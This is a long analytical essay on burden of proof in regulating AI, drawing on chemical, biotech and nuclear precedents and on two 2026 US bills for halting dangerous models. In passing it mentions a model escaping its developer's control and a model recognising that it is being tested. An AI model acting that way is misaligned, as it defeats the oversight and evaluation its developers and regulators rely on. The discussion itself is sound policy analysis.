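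Suppose a government is considering a lower standard of proof for suits against software companies. The change would deter an additional ten harmful products, each of which would do $5 million of damage, but also 30 useful products worth $1 million each. It would prevent $50 million of damage and lose $30 million of value, so the government should lower the standard. If each useful product were worth $2 million, the loss would be $60 million, and the government should leave the standard alone. The government can make either decision by comparing these amounts, without deciding whether 50% or 90% is the right degree of certainty for a court.

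A "more likely than not" standard can even undermine itself. If the law deters nearly all harmful conduct, most people who still come under suspicion are innocent. A court that takes this into account will rarely find anyone liable, which weakens the deterrent.

Blocking an AI model is a decision about the future, so the sum is simpler. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that blocking it would prevent if it is, and *B* the benefit lost if it is safe. Blocking is worthwhile if *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, or

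*q* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

This is a version of the break-even chance for a safeguard, with the lost benefits of a safe model as the cost. If *B* and *H* are both $2 billion, the government should block the model only when danger is more likely than not. If *B* stays the same but *H* is $198 billion, a 1% chance is enough. *B* should also include the investment that developers abandon because they fear officials will act on weak evidence.

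Premise 3 is therefore right that a costly safeguard needs a justification, but the cost doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. If critics must first "show" that AI is exceptional, they need as much evidence for a disclosure rule as for a ban, and as much to guard against a billion-dollar accident as against a catastrophe.

### Drugs, chemicals and benzene

Lawmakers have never settled on one allocation, even for products that can poison people.

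| Rule | Who produces the evidence | If the question stays open |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval since 1962 | The manufacturer | The drug stays off the market |
| US law on existing chemicals, 1976 | Mostly the regulator | The chemical stays on sale |
| EU registration of chemicals | The manufacturer or importer | A chemical with the required data can stay on sale |
| US limits on workplace exposure | The regulator | The old limit stays |

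The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the American market without requiring tests. Before the Environmental Protection Agency could order a company to test a chemical, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that a lot of it was reaching people or the environment. Without test results, it was hard to show a risk. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to choose the least burdensome measure that was adequate. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't properly considered milder options. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

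The European Union adopted a different rule, known as REACH, in 2006. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data, or they can't sell it. For the small share of substances that cause the most concern, a company also needs specific authorisation and has to show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. For the other chemicals, companies have to supply data but don't have to prove safety, and authorities that want to restrict one have to demonstrate an unacceptable risk.

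In its 1980 Benzene decision, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which set the new limit, had assumed that no level of exposure was safe. On the standard of proof, the lead opinion held that the agency first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. As a rough guide, it suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant.

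The agency had to show with better than 50% confidence that there was a risk, but the chance of harm could be far below 50%. The opinion also let the agency use cautious assumptions and didn't require scientific certainty. People who want AI safeguards often face a demand to prove that AI will cause a disaster. Under the Benzene test, they would only have to show that there is probably a significant chance of one.

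The agency did the calculations and restored the stricter limit in 1987. Two specialists in occupational disease, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, later estimated that the higher exposure during the years of delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia.

Defenders of the base-rate argument can reply that manufacturers usually acquired these duties only after people had died. The drug laws followed the poisonings of 1937 and the thalidomide birth defects. *Affirmative safety* cites infant cribs as a product whose makers must supply evidence of safety, but the strict American crib rules of 2011 followed the deaths of more than 30 babies in drop-side cribs. On this view, a developer should have to prove safety only once its kind of product has a bad record. REACH is a partial exception, because it requires data on thousands of chemicals that nobody has shown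 to be harmful. The history also does less to justify waiting for deaths than to explain how these duties arose, since a safety test in 1937 would have cost very little and saved more than 100 lives.

### Two federal bills

In 2026 the US Congress had two proposals before it that allocate the burden of proof for AI differently. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had been circulating a draft of one among lawmakers when Politico published it in October. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced its main rival, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives in July. Both proposals would let the government stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but would require it to justify the decision. Both set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

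Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

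The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before any hearing, based on a preliminary determination, and without warning the developer if the danger was too close to allow it. The suspension could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is much harder for a developer to show than that the Secretary was probably wrong.

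Both bills therefore place the burden of proving danger on the same party, but they differ in who bears the risk in the meantime. Anthropic's draft keeps the model in use until a judge is persuaded, while the FRONTIER Act allows it to be taken offline before then.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also differ over who produces the evidence. Both would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators and give them access to the largest developers' unredacted records. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that such evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the department might have to persuade a sceptical judge with weak evidence.

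Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the charge that the draft placed too heavy a burden on Commerce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government never uses the power when needed. He compared the draft with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also pointed out that in workplace emergencies a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's restrictions on state laws, but Cimino offered only further discussion on blocking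 models.

Anthropic had recent experience of the abuse it feared. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to American citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on June 30. S&P Global reported that Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The episode shows that officials can already stop a model without first proving anything to a court.

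Which bill has the better order of events depends partly on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that suspending a safe model for 45 days would cost $1 billion. If an accident would also cost $1 billion, the lowest figure in either bill, suspension makes sense only when an accident is more likely than not, and it seems reasonable to let a judge decide first. If an accident would cost $99 billion, suspension makes sense at a 1% chance, and a model left in use could do the damage before the judge ruled.

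The FRONTIER Act is better suited to the larger dangers, but it gives developers little protection from a mistaken or vindictive Secretary. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer, and courts could not review the first suspension until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Mowshowitz also wants the government to be able to take a model down first, but he would let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court. The developer would bear the risk of a short delay, but the government would still have to defend its evidence before an independent judge.

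## Biotechnology: early controls, relaxed as evidence came in

Developers seldom volunteer to take on the burden of proving that their technology is safe. Molecular biologists did so in 1974 for recombinant DNA, although it had not hurt anyone, and within about five years they had dropped most of that burden.

The technique was recombinant DNA, in which scientists cut a gene out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. Usually they insert the gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

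### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing experiments with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard that Berg might put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. As Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022), he worried that the bacteria could cause cancer in people. He telephoned Berg, who consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

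By 1974 simpler methods had brought such work within reach of many laboratories. That July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories wrote that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to start measuring the hazards.

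The pause had no legal force, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. It was precautionary, since nobody had shown any harm. But it was less extraordinary than most precautions, because the people who might have caused the harm accepted the restriction without a government compelling them.

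### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later in 1975, describes four quarrelsome days. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one working group which of them had handled germs that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted to very little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that the group proposed.

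On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and the powers of the workplace safety agency. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to agree on their own rules before someone else wrote them. Ordinary law influenced the scientists before anyone was injured, as defenders of the base-rate argument would expect, but it led them to adopt special safeguards.

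Four or five people voted against the final statement. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It called for stricter precautions at the start, to be adjusted as evidence came in. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers acknowledged that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

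During the pause, scientists did not run experiments whose risks were uncertain. After Asilomar they usually could, but under containment that might be stricter than necessary, and they had to test any supposedly harmless strain of bacteria rigorously before relying on it.

### The NIH guidelines

The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

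| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Those of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain procedures |
| P3 | Air flows inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |

Three further levels, EK1 to EK3, concerned the bacteria themselves. EK1 meant using K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept since the 1920s. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example so that it needed nutrients rarely found in nature or died in sunlight. A strain counted as EK2 only after its makers had sent the NIH data on how well it survived and an advisory committee had approved it.

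The official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledges that the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. But they bound few people. The NIH (1976) announced that they would govern its own laboratories and those it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. They were not law, although an agency could enforce them on anyone who took its money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977. Some would have extended the rules to private companies, but none of the 16 reached the floor of either house.

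Some cities did legislate. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis Campos recalls a packed hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, where a protester held a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" The city halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

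The rules hindered some research. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because cloning the human insulin gene required P4 containment, which Harvard lacked. The trip failed because rat DNA had contaminated the team's samples. Meanwhile, scientists working with Genentech had built the gene chemically, which let them avoid the strictest rules, and they made human insulin first. American regulators approved it in 1982, ten years after the first report of recombinant DNA, so the controls can't have delayed that product by much.

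### Testing the feared hazards

Fredrickson notes that the experiments the Asilomar scientists restricted as potentially hazardous were the ones needed to find out whether they were hazardous. Scientists resolved this partly by pooling what was already known about K-12. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections and bacterial genetics met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

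The NIH also tested a deliberately risky case, using bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. If these bacteria could infect a mouse with polyoma, then laboratory bacteria carrying the DNA of a human virus might infect people. According to Time's 1977 article *Doomsday*, the work was due to start that summer in a sealed white trailer with airlocks and showers, behind barbed wire on the NIH campus.

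The results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Mark Israel, Malcolm Martin and colleagues had put the complete set of polyoma genes into weakened K-12 bacteria, then given the bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. None of these mice became infected. Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with recombinant DNA containing two copies of the virus's genes end to end, because cells can recover a working virus from such a pair.

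In a companion experiment, reported in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injecting the bare viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than injecting the virus, which scientists had handled for years. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected.

Critics thought the test was too easy. The magazine Grist, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, quotes a planner of the tests as calling the choices "molecular politics, not molecular biology". It reports that the planners preferred weakened bacteria to known germs partly because they wanted a reassuring result. The complaint is fair if the question was whether any bacterium could become dangerous, but most laboratories used K-12, so testing K-12 was relevant to their work. Grist also claims that the bacteria gave some animals tumours and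 that no major journal published the disturbing findings. The claim about journals is hard to reconcile with the team's report in *Science* that some of its DNA was infectious.

In December 1978, three months before *Science* published the polyoma results, the NIH issued its first big revision of the rules. It lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. The polyoma results therefore can't have been the main reason for relaxing the rules. The NIH relied much more on the Falmouth consensus and on the growing number of experiments that had gone ahead without trouble. Talbot thinks the most important change was a standing procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose one, the NIH published it for comment, and the committee voted in public. Revisions followed about every three months, and most loosened a restriction. In practice, people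 who wanted to keep a restriction increasingly had to justify it.

Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. This record is better evidence than aviation's safety record, because the NIH removed its safeguards in steps and the feared harms still didn't appear.

### Engineered crops

When companies wanted to plant engineered organisms in fields, the United States and Europe drew different conclusions from the same record. The White House's Coordinated Framework of 1986 comes close to making the base-rate argument official policy. It treated existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests as broadly adequate, and told regulators to assess whether the product itself poses different risks from a conventional one. The Food and Drug Administration applied this approach to food in 1992. An engineered tomato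 that is much like any other needs no special approval, though companies normally consult the agency before selling one.

American regulators have never judged plants purely by their traits. For decades the Department of Agriculture decided which plants to review largely by whether their developers had used DNA from a plant pest, which depends more on the method than on the plant. A 2020 rule exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024.

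European law regulates genetically altered organisms according to the method used to alter them. Since 1990, anyone who wants to plant or sell a genetically engineered organism has needed a risk assessment and authorisation, whatever the alteration does. Breeders can bombard seeds with radiation and keep any useful mutants without either, because the law exempts older methods with a long safety record. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption did not cover newer forms of gene editing, which usually make fewer and more predictable changes than radiation does.

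In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies published the most thorough review of the evidence. It examined some 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was less safe than other food. It compared rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten such food for twenty years, with rates in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and found no pattern suggesting harm. It did find that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides that many engineered crops tolerate, which was a serious problem for farming. It also found little sign that the crops had made American yields rise faster than before. The committee recommended that regulators choose which plants to test by how novel and potentially hazardous their traits are, regardless of whether the plants were conventionally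 bred or genetically engineered.

In 2010, after 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups, the European Commission had similarly concluded that engineered organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants, but the law did not change.

Both systems have drawbacks. American farmers lost export sales in 2006 when traces of an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the national supply, and Bayer, which owned the variety, later agreed to pay them up to $750 million. Nobody was known to have fallen ill, and liability worked much as supporters of the base-rate argument would expect. The European system mainly kept crops from being grown. BASF waited 13 years for permission to sell a potato engineered to make industrial starch, then moved its plant-science headquarters to the United States in 2012. EU farmers still grow only one engineered crop commercially,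 an insect-resistant maize, while livestock farmers import large quantities of engineered soya. A 2011 survey for the industry put the average cost of developing an engineered trait at $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulation. That figure covers approvals in many countries, so neither system is solely responsible for it.

The EU partly relaxed its rules on 17 June 2026, when it adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on plants made with new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the regulation's two categories. Plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced are treated much like conventional plants once officials have verified this. Plants with more complex changes stay under an adapted version of the old rules, and the lighter treatment isn't available for animals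 or microbes.

Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide can't qualify for the easier category, according to the Parliament's announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force, so the old law still covers gene-edited plants in the EU in late 2026 and will until at least mid-2028. The vote followed more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

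People disagreed about more than safety. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents accuse Parliament of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector. Someone can accept everything the National Academies found and still want labels on food, or worry about patents on seeds. This helps explain why the European controls lasted so long. When a safety rule also gives people a choice or protects a market, proving that the product is safe doesn't remove all the reasons for keeping the rule.

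### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for nobody to build mirror bacteria, again because of a potential risk. Some of them had worked towards building such bacteria themselves. None existed, and the scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away.

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form and their DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or struggle to destroy it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with few natural checks.

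The argument about mirror bacteria relies entirely on mechanism. There is no accident to cite and no base rate to calculate, and a strict reading of premise 4 would rule out the danger because nobody has demonstrated it. The mechanism differs from the one behind biologists' last great alarm, in the 1970s, so the fact that that alarm faded doesn't mean this one will. The fear then was that one extra gene would turn a feeble laboratory strain into a dangerous germ, and experts on gut infections had good reasons to think it wouldn't. Mirror bacteria worry specialists in immunity and ecology because several defences might fail together, for a reason they understand fairly well.

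The test is also harder to arrange, because scientists can study how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules but can't fully test a mirror bacterium without first making one. The signatories therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one, proposing that the work not go ahead unless compelling evidence shows that it would not pose extraordinary dangers.

Researchers discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The disagreement is now mostly about how far short of a living cell scientists should stop. Single mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists who work on them don't want to give up that research. As of late 2026, nobody has announced a mirror bacterium, but the restraint has hardly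 been tested, because even its supporters thought making one was many years away.

For the same reason, stopping sacrifices little. No company sells a product that needs living mirror cells, no patients are waiting for one, and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. In the break-even rule, *C* is small and *L* could be enormous, so even a small chance that the biologists are right justifies waiting.

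### What carries over to AI

Sceptics of regulation take Asilomar as a warning to scientists against voicing their worries in public. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* blames the molecular biologists for inadvertently prompting calls for regulation by doing so. Berg was reluctant to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Pollack and Cobb draw the opposite lesson, that the controls allowed scientists to use the technique safely.

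Fredrickson thinks neither side should judge Asilomar by what happened later, because nobody at the meeting knew that none of the feared hazards would appear or that the technique would prove enormously useful. Judged by what they knew, the scientists did well. They paused a few kinds of experiment for about seven months and accepted several years of heavier containment when they could not rule out spreading cancer.

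The American controls were easy to relax because one agency had issued them as guidelines and could amend them every few months. Loosening the European rules required a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the Parliament and the member states. People who want early AI safeguards without being stuck with them could include a procedure like the American one, with a regular review and an official who can lower the requirements.

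Other parts of the biotechnology case apply less well to AI. The biologists who met in 1975 were few enough to fit into a converted chapel, and most depended on public money, so a funder could enforce rules that no legislature had passed. The most capable AI models come from companies that compete with one another and pay for their own research. For companies that funded their own work, the NIH guidelines were voluntary.

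The biological hazard was also easier to contain and measure than the hazard from AI. Researchers could establish whether a mouse had caught polyoma. Developers can test an AI model in a sealed computer system, and some results are just as reliable, such as whether it can find a software flaw. But a model, unlike a mouse, may recognise that it is being tested, and much of the harm it does in use will depend on what millions of people ask of it.

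Evidence of safety also stayed valid for longer in biology. Thousands of laboratories used the same strain, K-12, so what the experts at Falmouth learned about it in 1977 still applied to the bacteria in use in 1983. AI developers replace their best models within months. A safety test that finds no problems in one model is some evidence about the next, but weaker evidence if the next has abilities the first lacked, so evidence can't build up as steadily to justify loosening the controls.

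Legislators who write AI laws face the same choice between regulating the product and regulating the process. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a process rule, because it selects models by how developers made them. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a small model can inherit the abilities of a large one and escape the rule. This resembles the complaint that European law ignored irradiated seeds but covered gene-edited ones. The National Academies' advice to look at the traits of the product seems right for AI too, but it is harder to follow, because a regulator can compare an engineered tomato with an ordinary one, which people have eaten for centuries, while the closest comparison for a new AI model is last year's model, which has been in use for only a year.

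## Nuclear technology: special control from the start

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. This question was graver than the one the biologists at Asilomar faced, and the physicists had no past cases to consult.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb's heat could start such reactions in the air around it, and that their heat would then start more. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints an interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, took the fear to his superior,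 Arthur Compton. Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski later worked through the problem more thoroughly. The best-known version of his analysis is LA-602, a secret report he wrote with Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test, but Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the test.

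The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy. A reaction can spread only if the gain is faster, and otherwise it dies out.

To estimate the gain, the physicists needed to know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. They deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that nearly every hard enough collision would cause a reaction and that every reaction would release a large amount of energy. The loss was easier to calculate. At such temperatures electrons break free of their atoms, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes.

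The safety factor is the energy lost divided by the energy that fusion produces. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, but it never falls below about 1.6.

The small safety factor of 1.6 applies only at around 100 billion degrees, more than a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. In a smaller ball, the particles produced by fusion would escape before they could heat the nitrogen. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated that this would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The plutonium core at Trinity was about nine centimetres across. Radiation escaping from such a large ball of hot air would also collide with fast electrons and carry off even more energy.

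The physicists could answer Teller's question of whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere because they understood the forces between nuclei well enough to calculate a worst case. A base rate could not have answered it. Armies had set off millions of conventional explosives without igniting the air, but none of those explosions came near the temperatures at which nitrogen fuses. No atomic bomb had been detonated, and with no past cases Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50% chance of disaster on the first trial.

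### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the magazine *The American Weekly*. By her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints this passage, which made the interview famous.

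The number almost certainly didn't come from a calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, and Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier said that Buck misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that described him as risking the planet.

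If he did, he set a very lax standard of proof. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives, without counting future generations. Kent compared such risks with government limits on radiation exposure and concluded that a consistent policy would tolerate at most about a one in a million billion chance of global catastrophe per year. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

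Bethe's public statements grew firmer over time. Time quoted him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In the March 1946 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". Thirty years later, according to Inside Science, he wrote that ignition was not a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". LA-602 itself ends by recommending further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

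So the developers met a burden of proof and were right, but they chose the standard and judged their own evidence in secret. On the night of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Kent would rather have experts with no stake in a project debate the acceptable risk well before the project starts.

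### A state monopoly

Congress put nuclear technology under special control within a year of the war's end. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in the country. Private citizens could not own a plant able to make such material in quantity. Transferring more than a trivial amount of uranium ore required a licence. The commission could distribute fissionable material for research and medicine, but never enough for one recipient to build a bomb.

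The secrecy rules were just as unusual. Congress restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission released the data. Such information counted as secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if no official had marked it secret. In 1979 the government used these rules to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though its author had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, when other publications printed similar material.

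Defenders of the base-rate argument ask for proof that a technology is exceptional. In 1946 Congress had that proof for nuclear technology, both from physics and from the use of the bomb. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT, while the best chemical explosives of the time were perhaps 50% more powerful than TNT. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb small enough to carry in an aircraft could destroy the centre of a city. The two bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year.

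By that standard, the controls on weapons were hardly precautionary. The monopoly on civilian uses was precautionary, since no nuclear power station yet existed to cause harm. In the act's opening section, Congress described the military significance of the bomb as "evident" but the effects of civilian use as impossible to determine. It added that any law on the subject would need revising from time to time.

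The first big revision came after eight years. *Atomic Energy Acts* traces it to Republicans on the congressional joint committee, who had always favoured private development and began drafting amendments in 1950. By 1954 President Eisenhower, the commission, scientists and industry all wanted a change, although many Democrats still thought that only the government should run nuclear power plants. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, companies could get licences to build and own reactors, but the fuel stayed government property until Congress changed that rule in 1964.

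Private companies still hesitated, because one bad accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress capped the total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, most of which the government would pay. One premise of the base-rate argument is that liability restrains careless firms, but Congress deliberately weakened liability for nuclear power and relied on licensing instead.

### Weapons and the uranium bottleneck

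The controls on weapons later became international. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, five countries that already had the bomb promised to work towards disarmament, and the others promised never to acquire it. In return, the countries without the bomb kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, as long as the agency's inspectors could check how they used it. Inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, so that nobody can divert enough for a bomb without being noticed.

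In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries relied on an American or Soviet guarantee and some never wanted a bomb. The treaty also failed in several places. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But South Africa dismantled six finished weapons and then joined.

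The regime works as well as it does largely because the material for a weapon is physically hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon normally needs about 90%. The two main kinds of uranium are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so separating them takes thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Making plutonium instead requires a reactor and a plant to process its spent fuel. Either route is expensive, takes years and is hard to hide.

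In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue against nonproliferation for AI and would largely replace it with resilience. They point out that even with a bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. (Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.) They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known. They add that controls on AI would need rebuilding every few years, unlike the nuclear regime.

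That contrast is overstated. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group to tighten their rules. Inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that they had missed a large secret programme in Iraq, and governments then negotiated stronger inspection powers. Enrichment also became less of a bottleneck. Early American enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world, but centrifuges fit into an ordinary-looking building. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This supports another of Kapoor and Narayanan's warnings, that a defence built on one bottleneck can fail when somebody finds a cheaper way through it.

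### Are chips the uranium of AI?

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that advanced chips are a partial bottleneck. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of specialised processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best processors and depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and trace, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city.

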